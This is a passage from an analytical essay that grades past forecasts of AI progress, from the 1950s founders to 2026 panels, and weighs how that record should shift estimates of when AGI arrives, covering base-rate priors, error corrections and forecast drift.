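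Schmidt's one-year deadline passed on July 17, 2026. Soon after he made the forecast, AI solved five of the six problems at the July 2025 Olympiad, but those were puzzles with known answers, as Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) points out. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points. Marcus called this "clearly impressive" in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines* (2026). Two days after Schmidt's deadline, an AI model resolved the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, as Roytburg reported in *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'* (2026). The Navier–Stokes solution followed in September.

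Schmidt was right, or at worst slightly early, if a world-class mathematician is someone who solves problems that have defeated the best people in the field, but he may have been wrong if the phrase means someone who can do everything such a person does. In *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics*, Schneier (2026) still judged in August that AI was nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians, despite results at the level of PhD researchers.

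The choice of meaning reverses which forecaster scores better. If "likely" meant 70% and "pure fantasy" meant 5%, Schmidt's Brier penalty is 0.09 and Marcus's is 0.90 under the first meaning. Under the second, Schmidt's is 0.49 and Marcus's is close to zero. Even under the second meaning, "fantasy" was a poor word for something that came this close to happening on time.

Schmidt and Marcus agree on more than their exchange suggests. Schmidt expected mathematics and programming to come first because an AI system can practice them endlessly without any data from the physical world. Marcus gave a similar reason for caution in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* (2026), after OpenAI released a large batch of results in October. He thought the results might be a real step toward AGI, or might come from artificial training data and automatic proof checking, and so have no use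 in subjects where a computer can't check the answer. OpenAI had published too little about its method for him to tell which.

### What the sceptics got right

Marcus also makes predictions with deadlines. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he counted 16 of his 17 "high confidence" predictions for 2025 as correct. AGI did not arrive, although Elon Musk had guessed in 2024 that AI would be smarter than any one human by about the end of 2025. Models continued to make up facts and make reasoning errors.

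He was also right that companies would promote AI agents heavily and that the agents would be unreliable outside narrow uses. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that January that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year. At the end of the year, the computer scientist Cal Newport asked, *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* Sceptics who doubted that AI could see as well as it could write still have a point. Errors in visual perception accounted for most of the wrong answers in Humanity's First Exam, a November 2026 test of questions that people find easy.

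If Marcus had given each of the 17 predictions a 95% chance, his Brier score would be about 0.06, which is excellent. But many of them were safe, such as that copyright lawsuits would continue, that few if any radiologists would lose their jobs to AI, and that AI would replace less than 10% of the workforce. Someone who expected AGI in 2028 could have agreed with nearly all of these. Even *AI 2027* described the agents of 2025 as unreliable. The record shows that Marcus is a sound judge of what AI won't do within a year, but it gives little reason to prefer his view of the distance to AGI over the views of people who made the same predictions.

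*Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*, by davegoldblatt, describes a check of 2,218 claims from Marcus's posts between 2022 and 2026. This count is more ambitious but has the same problem, because its total gives a safe prediction as much weight as a risky one.

Marcus was less accurate about funding and valuations. He doubted that OpenAI would raise another large round of funding, and later admitted he had been "flat out wrong about investors." He then suggested, with medium confidence, that the valuations of major AI companies might start to fall in 2025, but OpenAI's rose sharply that year. His warnings about competition have held up well. In *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026), he recalls warning in 2023 that OpenAI would lose its lead and that price wars would keep profits low. However, a company can lose money on a technology that is improving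 quickly.

Of Marcus's predictions, the most relevant to AGI concerns ten difficult tasks that he proposed to Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, at the end of 2024. Ordinary people could do some of them, and only exceptional people could do the others. Marcus predicted that no single system would solve more than four by the end of 2025, and in September 2026 he wrote in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that AI had still solved "approximately zero." Marcus is judging his own challenge, and someone else might count differently. He and Brundage have a bet on the tasks that runs to the end of 2027, the year by which Musk now expects AI to be superhuman at everything digital.

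## Where the forecasts erred alike and where they differed

The table covers seven sets of forecasts. It separates the tournaments of 2019 to 2022 from the later one-year surveys because their results were so different.

| Forecasts | What they predicted | How far ahead | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's founders, 1957–1970 | A chess champion, human-level AI | 10–34 years | Too early. Chess took four times as long as predicted, and AGI has not arrived |
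| Surveys of AI researchers, 2016–2024 | Narrow tasks, hard mathematics, HLMI | 3–50 years | 2016 tasks about right overall. Nine of the 2022 tasks 2–10 years too late. A Millennium Prize problem 28 years too late |
| Tournaments, 2019–2022 | Test scores, an Olympiad gold medal | Mostly 1–3 years | Too late. Two scores rose about 2 and 7 times as fast as forecast, and the gold medal came 5–10 years sooner |
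| One-year surveys and panels, 2025–2026 | Test scores, time horizon, revenue | About 1 year | 2025 scores about right. 2025 revenue nearly twice the forecast. 2026 time horizon too late |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | The path to superintelligence | Up to 3 years | Somewhat too early so far, at 65–90% of the forecast pace |
| Company leaders and Hinton, 2015–2025 | Driverless cars, radiology, written code | 3 months to 9 years | Too early, by up to a year for code at Anthropic and by 5 years or more for mass driverless service |
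| Sceptics, 2019–2025 | What AI would not do | 1 year to never | Too late on exams and mathematics, mostly right about AI at work |

### Test scores, physical work and revenue

Since about 2019, most forecasts of AI test scores have predicted that AI would reach them later than it did, whether the forecasts came from Metaculus users, superforecasters or AI experts. Forecasts of machines doing physical work, such as driving cars and folding laundry, mostly predicted success too early. But the people who promised driverless cars were usually selling them, so it is hard to tell whether the error came from the subject or the forecaster. Rodney Brooks, who was not selling driverless cars, predicted when a driverless service would operate in ten cities and was off by only about a year.

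Every AGI forecast whose date has passed was also too early, but nobody can show that a forecast was too late until AGI arrives.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has written that models are becoming more impressive at the rate predicted by people who expect AGI soon, but more useful only at the rate predicted by people who expect it late. Epoch AI thought the 2025 survey largely supported this, except that revenue grew faster than either group expected. The blogger behind Planned Obsolescence, who answered the same survey, guessed somewhat too high on test scores and much too low on revenue, and called this the reverse of the conventional wisdom.

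One revenue forecast may have been too early. In the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner sketched AI revenue of about $100 billion a year. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) judged actual revenue to be well behind, using spring reports of about $45 billion a year for OpenAI and Anthropic together. By July, Todd put their combined revenue at about $100 billion, so a grader's verdict could have changed within months.

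### The 1960s and the 2020s

The founders expected AI too early, while most recent forecasters of test scores expected progress too late. The two sets of forecasts are not fully comparable, because the founders mostly forecast human-level AI. Their closest equivalent to a test-score forecast was for chess, which took 40 years instead of the predicted ten. In 2022, superforecasters expected an Olympiad gold medal to take 13 years, and it took less than three. These two cases suggest that the usual error has reversed, but they are only one comparison, and carmakers' forecasts were still too early in the 2010s.

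The AI Impacts surveys make a cleaner comparison, because the respondents in 2016 and 2022 answered the same questions. By Alexander's count, the 2016 group's errors were balanced between too early and too late, while the 2022 group's were all too late. But Alexander was grading in 2023, and the earliest date the 2022 group gave for any task was 2024, so none of its forecasts could yet have proved too early. The evidence of a change is the nine tasks that AI had already done before the 2022 group expected.

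### Which forecasters did better

AI experts beat superforecasters on the four AI questions from the 2022 tournament, and they also expected advanced AI sooner. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives medians of 2046 for the experts and 2060 for the superforecasters. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, assuming that AGI arrives this century. The two exercises used different definitions and different experts, so the dates are not strictly comparable, but superforecasters no longer appear to expect advanced AI later than experts do.

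A single forecaster's errors can change direction just as quickly. After overestimating test scores for 2025, Planned Obsolescence made ten predictions about what AI would be able to do in 2026. For each of five subjects, it gave one task an 80% chance and a harder one a 20% chance. In August, it reported that AI was reaching the tasks 30% to 50% faster than predicted. Mathematics was far ahead of the forecast, with several systems scoring full marks at the 2026 Olympiad. Event planning was roughly on track, and no AI was close to organizing a 100-guest wedding. Like Todd's October scorecard, this early grading will have caught more underestimates than overestimates.

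Company leaders were far too early about driverless cars, but their recent forecasts of what AI can do have been among the most accurate. They have also been slow to change their estimates of how far away AGI is. A participant in the forum discussion *The case for AGI by 2030* pointed out that Dario Amodei had put something much like AGI two to three years away, and that twenty months later he still put it two to three years away. The scenario in *AI 2027* has proved somewhat too early, but it was faster than its writers' own median forecasts.

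No exercise has put the same questions to researchers, superforecasters, company leaders and scenario writers, so the record doesn't show which group forecasts best. Prieto found no bias in an earlier series of Metaculus forecasts, made by some of the site's best forecasters and by AI safety experts. On questions about quantities, these forecasts scored better than those in the later tournament with prize money, with an average logarithmic score of 1.77 against 0.70. That could mean choosing good forecasters matters more than paying them, but the earlier average covers only 11 questions, which may have been easier.

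AI may also be unusually hard for everyone to forecast. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, 56 of them about AI. The site's forecasts beat a simple formula based on past frequencies by 1.25 points overall, but by only 0.88 on the AI questions.

### One year ahead and three years ahead

The one-year forecasts for 2025 did well, but the roughly three-year forecasts from 2022 did badly. The 2025 forecasters also judged their own uncertainty about the tests reasonably well.

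In other exercises, a shorter range did not reliably make forecasts more accurate. The forecasters of 2021 badly underestimated the MATH score only one year ahead. Prieto found that forecasts were no less accurate on questions due in about two years than on those due within one. The State of AI Report, an annual review that ends with predictions for the next twelve months, has graded 69 of them since 2018, counting 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. A third of these one-year predictions were therefore wrong, but they carry no probabilities, so the share of misses may mostly reflect how bold they were.

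The forecasters of 2025 were also luckier in their timing. Many answered after seeing the scores of OpenAI's o3, which used the method behind much of the following year's progress. The 2022 tournament closed a month before ChatGPT came out and almost two years before the first models like o3. A forecast made shortly before a jump in AI's abilities will probably underestimate progress over any period that includes the jump.

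### Explaining the errors

The founders and the researchers of 2016 both misjudged which tasks are hard. In Levermore's data, the researchers had given eight of the 32 tasks a better than even chance of being done by early 2023, and AI had done four of those eight. The other four were three video games and folding laundry. AI had also done six tasks that the researchers had expected to take ten years, five of which involved language or code.

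Forecasters still misjudge how hard tasks are for AI. Some who expected slow progress on the computer-use test OSWorld thought models would struggle to interpret the screen, but Epoch AI notes that a model can do much of the test without looking at one. The analyst who graded the survey underestimated the difficulty of FrontierMath. About three quarters of its problems are labeled undergraduate or graduate level, so the analystthought a score of 75% by the end of 2025 was reasonable, but the best score was little more than half that. The labels described difficulty for people and were a poor guide to which problems AI could solve.

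But misjudging difficulty should cause errors in both directions, as it did in 2016, so it does not explain why forecasters so often predicted that AI would reach test scores later than it did. It also does not explain the errors about revenue, where forecasters were not comparing tasks.

Reading an exponential trend as a straight line makes forecasts too late. This mistake fits Todd's low forecast for FrontierMath, and perhaps the forecasts for the cybersecurity test Cybench. But many people who underestimated revenue had expected it to double or triple in a year, which is exponential growth, though slower than what happened. The panel's forecast for the time horizon also matches the exponential trend from 2019 to 2025. In both cases, forecasters expected exponential growth but at too low a rate. Straight-line thinking also can't explain the forecasts that were too early, such as those by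 Simon and the carmakers.

Those forecasts fit better with the habit of treating a test as if it were the whole ability. The founders thought a machine that could play chess would be most of the way to general intelligence, and the carmakers thought a car that could drive some streets was nearly ready to sell. People who think this way will expect AGI and its effects too soon. But the habit doesn't affect forecasts of the test scores themselves, and it should have made forecasters overestimate revenue, which they underestimated.

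Incentives explain some of the company leaders' errors. They do not explain why AI researchers, who gain from excitement about their field, predicted that AI's advances in mathematics would come decades later than they did, or why forecasters competing for prizes expected gains in test scores too late. Some AI Digest participants gave incentives too much weight and wrongly expected companies to keep quiet about high scores on Cybench.

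AI progress may also have sped up, which would make forecasts based on earlier progress too late. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this on four measures of progress by fitting several kinds of curve to the earlier results and checking how well each predicted the later ones. Three of the measures were an index of many tests, an index of mathematics tests, and the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, on which steady doubling appears as a straight line. On these three, a single straight line did worse than two separate lines, one of them for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Progress was two to three times as fast among reasoning models as among other models.

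The faster progress of reasoning models has a large effect on forecasts. On Epoch AI's general index, the best score rose 6 points a year among non-reasoning models and 14 among reasoning models. The better of the first reasoning models, released in September 2024, scored about 137. At 6 points a year, the best score would have reached 147 by June 2026. OpenAI's o3 reached 147 in April 2025, and by June 2026 the best score was 162.

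The time horizon changed similarly, growing about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year by early 2026, according to *METR time horizons now 10x year*. At the later rate, it would grow from the panel's starting point in April 2026 to about 7.5 hours by the end of the year, more than twice the panel's forecast.

Faster progress since 2024 helps explain the errors about the Olympiad, the time horizon and probably the Millennium Prize problems. It came too late to explain the errors about MATH in 2021 or the nine tasks that AI had done by 2023. The speedup may also be mostly limited to mathematics and programming, where developers can train models intensively because a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI found no speedup on its fourth measure, a programming test that allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, though it had only about a year of data from before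 reasoning models. The uneven results for 2026 are consistent with a speedup limited to certain kinds of task.

### SWE-bench Verified and the 2016 survey

SWE-bench Verified shows that forecasts of test scores are not always too late. Both the AI Digest participants and *AI 2027* predicted higher scores for 2025 than AI systems achieved, even though progress in programming was fast that year. Some participants reasoned that scores usually climb quickly once a test is partly solved, rather than assuming a straight-line trend. Epoch AI doubts that flawed questions explain the shortfall, since it estimates that they make up only 5% to 10% of the test, and suggests that the shortfall may even have been chance. Raising every forecast for 2025 to correct for past caution would have made this one less accurate.

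Levermore's other version of the grading, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, also finds the survey nearly balanced, though it gives a Brier score of 0.19 instead of 0.21. But the survey is an exception only when a grader counts all the tasks together.

### How many separate errors there were

Graders have checked well over a hundred forecasts about AI, but these provide far fewer independent pieces of evidence. Epoch AI found that progress on the five tests for 2025 was closely correlated, perhaps because the tests all partly measure the same general capability. The exercises also share people and data. The forecaster at Planned Obsolescence took the AI Digest survey, and the AI Futures Project helped analyze it. METR's time horizon appears in the panel's forecasts, in Todd's and in the grading of *AI 2027*.

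About five surprises account for the errors. The founders' methods did not extend beyond small problems, and rare cases delayed driverless cars. Language models improved abruptly between 2021 and 2023, reasoning models sped up progress again from late 2024, and customers paid for AI sooner than forecasters expected. The forecast dates were too early because of the first two surprises and too late because of the other three. The fifth surprise probably depended on the third and fourth.

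## How the record should change an estimate of the distance to AGI

In 2016 Muehlhauser asked whether people should adjust their own views of AI's future "to correct for patterns we can observe in earlier predictions." There are more patterns to choose from now, and they conflict. Someone who thinks AGI is ten years away can find arguments in the record for changing that estimate to five years or to thirty.

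### "Every AGI date so far has failed"

People have predicted AGI since the 1950s, and every predicted date that has come due has been wrong. That would be true whether AGI were 4 years away or 54, so it does not by itself support the simplest argument for a later date, which is that today's near dates are probably wrong as well.

Suppose that AGI will arrive in either 2030 or 2080. Every forecast that it would arrive before December 2026 is wrong in both cases, so those failures can't favor either date. In computer chess, Simon predicted a machine champion by 1967. His forecast was still unfulfilled in 1996, and Deep Blue beat Kasparov the next year.

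The count of failures is also one-sided, because until AGI arrives, a forecast can be proved wrong only by being too early. Suppose that in 1990 a hundred people each predicted a different year, from 1991 to 2090. By the end of 2026, 36 of them have been wrong, and a critic could say that every forecast graded so far was too early. If AGI then arrives in 2027, one person is right and the other 63 were too late. Their forecasts had looked better than the earlier ones only because they could not yet be tested.

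Selective memory makes the count even more one-sided. A confident early date that fails makes a good story, so people still quote Simon's promise of machines that could do any human work by 1980, but rarely mention the 42% in Michie's 1972 poll who put human-level AI more than 50 years away.

Failed forecasts can still lower trust in whoever produced them. Suppose that in 1960 you trusted two forecasting methods equally. The first gave a 90% chance of human-level machines by 1980, and the second gave 10%. No such machines existed by 1980, an outcome nine times as likely under the second method as under the first, so your trust in the first should have fallen from 50% to 10%. Forecasts from anyone still using it in 1981 deserved little attention.

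This reply is sound, but it applies only to forecasts that share the failed method. The founders reasoned from small programs that solved well-defined problems. A forecaster who extends the trend in METR's time horizon may also be wrong, but not for the same reason as Simon. Distrusting a whole group of people also requires evidence that they err more than others. Armstrong and Sotala wrote in *How We're Predicting AI* that "no category of predictors stands out from the crowd," though their classification of experts was faulty.

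The argument is strongest against forecasters who learn nothing when a predicted date passes. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, a post on an effective altruism forum, says that Ray Kurzweil looks for a way to interpret a failed prediction as "essentially correct," while Elon Musk postpones the date by a year. A forecaster who does either gives others a reason to discount the next date, whether it is near or far.

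### Failure as a base rate

The years without AGI may be more informative than the failed forecasts. The example of 2030 and 2080 took the date as fixed, but nobody knows how hard AGI is to build. If it were easy, somebody would probably have built it by now, so each year of failure is some evidence that it is hard.

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, worked out how strong this evidence is. Davidson considered someone who has been isolated since 1956 and has learned each year only how much effort went into AI research and whether AGI existed yet. He asked what chance this person should give to AGI by a certain date, where AGI means programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

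One traditional answer comes from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all you know is that it has risen on each of the past *n* days. Laplace's rule gives (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), as though you had also seen one day with a sunrise and one without. Applied to AGI, the rule gives a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of success next year after *n* years of failure. After 70 years, that chance is 1/72.

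The rule gives implausibly high odds at the start. With no failures yet, the chance of success is 1/2, so the researchers at Dartmouth should have expected even odds of AGI within a year and a 91% chance within ten. The answer also depends on the unit of time. If each attempt lasts a month instead of a year, the ten-year figure rises to 99%.

Davidson's remedy is to let the forecaster choose the chance of AGI in the first year. In the simplest version, a first-year chance of 1/*N* falls to 1/(*N* + *n*) after *n* years of failure. Davidson's central choice is 1/300, which seventy years of failure since 1956 reduce to 1/370.

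The chance that AGI does not arrive in the next ten years is the product of the chances of failure in each year, given failure in the years before. That chance is 369/370 for next year, 370/371 for the year after, and so on up to 378/379 for the tenth year. Each denominator except the last cancels with the next numerator, so the product is 369/379. The chance that AGI arrives within the ten years is therefore 10/379, or about 2.6%. Starting from 1/2, the same steps give 10/81, or about 12%.

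| First-year chance | Ten-year chance, as seen in 1956 | Yearly chance after 70 failures | Ten-year chance now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 91% | 1/72 | 12% |
| 1/50 | 17% | 1/120 | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 9.2% | 1/170 | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 3.2% | 1/370 | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 1.0% | 1/1070 | 0.9% |

Seventy years of failure greatly lower the estimate of someone who started at 1/2, but barely change that of someone who started at 1/300 and so never expected AGI to come quickly. After identical evidence, the two estimates still differ by a factor of almost five, so they depend mostly on the starting assumption. Davidson concluded that the lack of AGI so far is not strong evidence against AGI by 2036. An estimate much below 5% for that date would mainly reflect a belief that AGI was always going to take hundreds or thousands of years.

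Davidson chose 1/300 by comparing AGI with other things people have tried to do. Davidson listed 11 ambitious goals that scientific fields eventually reached, and reaching them took a median of 75 years. Notable mathematical conjectures had about one chance in 170 of being resolved in any given year. Technologies that transformed work and society have been so rare that Davidson thought the first-year chance of AGI should be below 1/130. Davidson calls these arguments fairly weak and thinks a reasonable person could differ from the resulting numbers by a factor of three or more.

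A forecaster also has to decide how much past failure should lower the estimate. Someone who starts with a yearly chance of 1/100 and is almost certain how difficult AGI is might lower it only to 1/105 after 50 years without AGI. Someone who thinks AGI must be either very easy or very hard might lower it to 1/600, because those years would have ruled out "very easy." Davidson found both changes unreasonable and preferred a fall to about 1/150 or 1/200.

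Counting by years may be a mistake. If AGI depends on research effort or computing power, the past decade contained far more attempts than the 1960s, and the next may contain even more. Davidson's central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 was 4% when counting by years, 8% when counting by growth in the total work of AI researchers, and 15% when counting by growth in the computing power used for the largest AI systems. Davidson's overall estimate was 8%, with anything from 1% to 18% plausible.

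Davidson's estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 depends heavily on the chance assigned to the first year of research, which nobody can measure. The choice of starting year matters much less. With a first-year chance of 1/300, the estimate is 4.1% if research began in 1945 and 4.8% if it began in 2000. A reader of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a guide to Davidson's report, called the approach useless because a "first trial" is not clearly defined and has no sensible probability. The complaint is only half right, since uncertainty about when the trials began has little effect on the estimate.

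The more serious objection is that the person in isolation doesn't know what AI can do. In 2021 Davidson thought this made the near-term estimates too high, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI. AI systems have improved a lot since then, so ignoring what they can do may now make the estimates too low.

Experts who follow AI put the chance of AGI much higher than Davidson's rule does. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if they do, a 25% chance that they will agree by 2039. Together these imply roughly a 20% chance by 2039. Starting from 1/300, Davidson's rule gives 3.4% for the same 13 years. The definitions differ slightly, but most of the gap must come from what the experts have seen AI do, or think they have seen. A forecaster can start from a base rate, but seventy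 years without AGI are a poor reason not to adjust it.

### Correcting a forecast by its past error

Another approach is to adjust a current forecast by the size of a past error. Assuming AGI arrives this century, the panel's superforecasters gave a median date of 2047, about 21 years away when they answered.

Two corrections based on the track record move the same forecast, AGI in 21 years, to dates 23 years apart. In 2022 the median superforecaster expected AI to win an Olympiad gold medal in 2035, 13 years ahead, and AI won one in about three years. If AGI also takes three thirteenths of the forecast time, it is about five years away, and the date becomes 2031. Kokotajlo, however, estimates that progress has run at 0.75 times the pace *AI 2027* predicted. Dividing 21 years by 0.75 gives 28 years, and the date becomes 2054.

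Other errors from the record stretch the range further.

| Old forecast that supplies the correction | Pace multiplier | Corrected distance | Corrected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon on chess, 1957 | 0.25 | 84 years | 2110 |
| *AI 2027* | 0.75 | 28 years | 2054 |
| Superforecasters on the Olympiad, 2022 | 4.3 | 5 years | 2031 |
| AI researchers on a Millennium Prize problem, 2024 | 17 | 1 year | 2027 |

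None of these dates is a serious forecast. Anyone who can choose which past error to correct for can get almost any date, so a correction is justified only if there is reason to think the new forecast repeats that error.

In the AI Futures Project's method, the forecaster writes down a detailed path, waits, checks whether events are roughly following it, and, if they are, speeds up or slows down the rest of the path to match. The correction therefore applies to the remainder of the same forecast, made by the same people with the same assumptions. Applying the multiplier to someone else's forecast skips the check that justifies it.

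The figure 0.75 is a particularly bad choice for the panel. In 2026 AI fell somewhat behind a scenario that had superintelligence arriving by the end of 2027, but the time horizon grew much faster than the panel expected. Using the scenario's error to correct the panel's forecast would move its date later, even though the panel had expected too little progress.

The Olympiad ratio is a better guide because it comes from superforecasters, but it concerns one mathematics contest, in a field where developers can train models on problems whose answers a computer can check. Under the panel's definition, AGI must outperform top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, so its arrival date depends on the occupations where AI improves most slowly.

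Multiplying the answer from the 2026 panel's superforecasters by the old error may also correct for the same mistake twice. They had seen the Olympiad result and may already have adjusted for it.

Eli Lifland does have a reason for correcting a model's forecast. In 2025 the AI Futures Project's simulation gave December 2028 as the median date for a superhuman coder. Lifland gave 2030 instead because he suspected that the model contained mistakes nobody had found. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, he judges that 2030 now looks closer to right, and he again gives a later date than the new model does. The adjustment is smaller this time because the group has tested the new model more thoroughly. The old error came from overlooked flaws in the model, and the new model probably has some too.

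Forecasters disagree about whether delays in general carry over in this way. *AI Timelines*, which Habryka published in 2023, records a three-hour written conversation between Kokotajlo, Ege Erdil (then at Epoch AI) and Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy. Erdil thought Kokotajlo's forecast left too little room for Hofstadter's law, the joke that everything takes longer than you expect, even when you take the law into account. Kokotajlo replied that the law shouldn't be applied when extending a trend, since nobody halves the slope of decades of steady growth in computing power because projects tend to run late.

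Each is right about a different part of a forecast. A measured trend already includes past delays. METR's time horizon lengthened between 2019 and 2025 despite failed training runs and late data centers, so a further allowance for such things would count them twice. A plan lists only the steps that somebody thought of, and the unlisted ones cause the delay. In the conversation, Kokotajlo admitted to having fallen for the planning fallacy by assuming that AI companies would eagerly take the fastest route to AGI, and thought this mistake had shortened the forecast by a few years.

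Most AGI forecasts extend a measured trend for a few years and then describe a plan for getting from there to AGI. The record of late projects is a reason to allow more time for the plan, but it is little help in judging the trend.

### From test scores to AGI

Lifland and Erdil disagree about that second part. In April 2025 Lifland's median for AGI was 2031, while Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, put the full automation of remote work about 20 years away. They were predicting slightly different events, but the difference in wording doesn't explain a gap of some 14 years. A disagreement over test scores doesn't explain it either, because, as Epoch AI notes, Erdil doubts that the tests are very informative about AGI.

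Erdil's central question is which trend to extend. No test measures how much of the world's remote work AI could do. A forecaster who extended the trend in workers' share of the American economy would conclude that automation is a century or more away. Those who expect AGI soon seem to be extrapolating from a general sense of how impressive AI is, but nobody knows how impressive a system has to be before it can do everyone's job.

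Erdil preferred revenue. Jobs that Americans could do from home pay about $7.4 trillion a year in total. Multiplying by four for the whole world gives about $30 trillion, which Erdil lowered to $20 trillion because other countries have fewer such jobs. If the yearly sales of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, kept growing at their long-run rate, they would reach $20 trillion in seven or eight years.

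Erdil did not expect AI revenue to keep growing at that pace. The revenue of internet companies roughly doubled every year in the 1990s, then doubled at most twice more, after inflation, over the next 25 years. If growth in AI revenue slows even moderately as the industry gets bigger, the timeline lengthens from seven or eight years to two decades. Erdil still gave a 30% chance that remote work would be fully automated within ten years.

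Lifland's earlier date depends on AI speeding up AI research before it can do most other work. Erdil doubted that the speedup would be large, because research also requires experiments, which need computing power and data that better code can't supply. Erdil gave about a 10% chance that, at some point in the following decade, software progress would become ten times as fast for at least a few months without much growth in computing power.

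Test scores can't settle this dispute. If both people expect a score of 80% and the score is 80%, the result doesn't favor either view. The survey for 2025 supports this, since people who expected AGI soon and people who expected it much later forecast the tests about equally well. The 2022 tournament also found no link between short-range accuracy and views about distant risks. Sarma and colleagues add that even coworkers with similar backgrounds who have seen the same evidence often disagree widely about when AGI will arrive. More data of the same kind will probably not resolve these disagreements.

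Test scores should still change some people's dates. Many people put AGI far away because they expected AI to struggle with hard tests, and they have to reconsider. Lifland did so in 2022, moving his date for transformative AI about ten years closer after underestimating AI's scores on two tests. The researchers who put a Millennium Prize solution in the 2050s should also reconsider if their dates for human-level AI depended on mathematics staying hard. The record of low forecasts weakens this reason for a late date, but not Erdil's reasons.

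Revenue is a better test of the forecasts, because Erdil wrote that it would be surprising if the AI industry's revenue kept doubling every year or faster for eight years. The combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic doubled about four times in 19 months, from about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024 to about $100 billion in July 2026. That is far from the slowdown Erdil expected, so somebody who shares Erdil's reasoning should expect AGI earlier than before.

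The revenue growth should not move them all the way. Going from $100 billion to $20 trillion takes between seven and eight more doublings, and the internet companies also grew this fast before their growth slowed. Revenue is also an imperfect measure of automation, since customers may pay for tools that make workers faster without replacing any.

Habryka's three participants also agreed that they would expect AGI substantially sooner if an AI that had learned one type of video game could quickly pick up a very different one. This ability to carry learning over to new tasks is close to what the two sides dispute when they argue about what test scores mean, so forecasting it would be more informative about the distance to AGI than another forecast of a mathematics score.

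### When estimates keep moving the same way

The last argument is based on how the forecasts have changed rather than on their errors. If estimated dates for AGI keep getting earlier, and you expect that to continue, you should make your own estimate earlier now.

This rests on a sound principle, that a rational forecaster can expect their estimate to change but shouldn't expect it to rise or fall on average. Suppose you give AGI by 2035 a 30% chance, but you think that by next year you will have either raised this to 50% or left it alone, with equal probability. Your expected estimate for next year is 40%, so your estimate today should already be 40%.

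The principle applies to probabilities, not to median dates, which can move later for good reasons. A forecaster who gives AGI a 3.4% chance each year will always have a median 20 years away. Every year without AGI moves that date back a year, and the forecaster can predict this. The chance of AGI by the original date still follows the principle. It starts at 50%, then falls to about 48% if the first year passes without AGI or rises to 100% if AGI arrives. Weighted by their probabilities, these outcomes average 50%. A median date that moves back a year every year is therefore not proof of bias.

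The recent history of AGI forecasts shows how a rule of following the drift would have done.

| Period | Direction | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 to early 2025 | Earlier | AI researchers on HLMI: 2060 to 2047. Erdil on remote work: about 2063 to about 2045 |
| April 2025 to January 2026 | Later | Kokotajlo on AGI: 2028 to December 2030. Lifland on AGI: 2031 to 2035 |
| January to August 2026 | Earlier | Kokotajlo on the Automated Coder: late 2029 to November 2027. Lifland: early 2032 to January 2030 |

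Other forecasters mostly moved their dates in the same direction as them. The Metaculus community and Dario Amodei also moved theirs later during 2025, with Benjamin Todd a rare exception. The forecasters who revised their dates between January and April 2026 moved them earlier.

The direction of the drift reversed twice in this time. Someone who followed it in early 2025 would have moved their date earlier just before most forecasters moved theirs later. If they had followed it again in January 2026, they would have moved their date later, and the forecasts would have started moving earlier again within months. The rule of following the drift failed at both turning points, though this is thin evidence and all that these three periods provide.

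Some of the movement came from a change in what was being forecast rather than from news about AI. Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project had not made clear whether its dates allowed for governments or companies slowing AI down, and its members had not all assumed the same thing. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* specifies that the dates assume AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, a change that can bring a date closer with no new evidence.

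The strongest case for following the drift rests on the longer record, in which the reversal of 2025 is a small interruption. Lifland's median was about 2060 in 2021, and in 2025 it was never later than 2035. Sarma and colleagues find that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved toward earlier dates over about five years, and they argue that this agreement strengthens the signal.

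The agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because people using all these methods were reacting to the same events. The releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4 gave both the researchers in the surveys and the traders in the markets reason to revise their dates. Successive revisions can also easily go in the same direction by chance. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, three in a row would go the same way a quarter of the time.

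A forecaster who has revised in the same direction several times should look for a cause. Todd traced a series of low forecasts to a habit of averaging an old, slow trend with a new, fast one. Someone with this habit will have to revise a little further every time the fast trend continues, and can avoid these repeated revisions by immediately giving the fast trend the weight it deserves. Without a cause like this, past revisions in one direction are no better a reason to change an estimate than the errors in the table of corrections.

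### What old long-range forecasts can teach

All five arguments would be easier to judge if people knew how accurate forecasts of ten years or more usually are. In 2019, Muehlhauser investigated this for Open Philanthropy by looking for studies that had checked large collections of old forecasts and commissioning a new study. He mainly found that it is hard to learn much of value from those forecasts.

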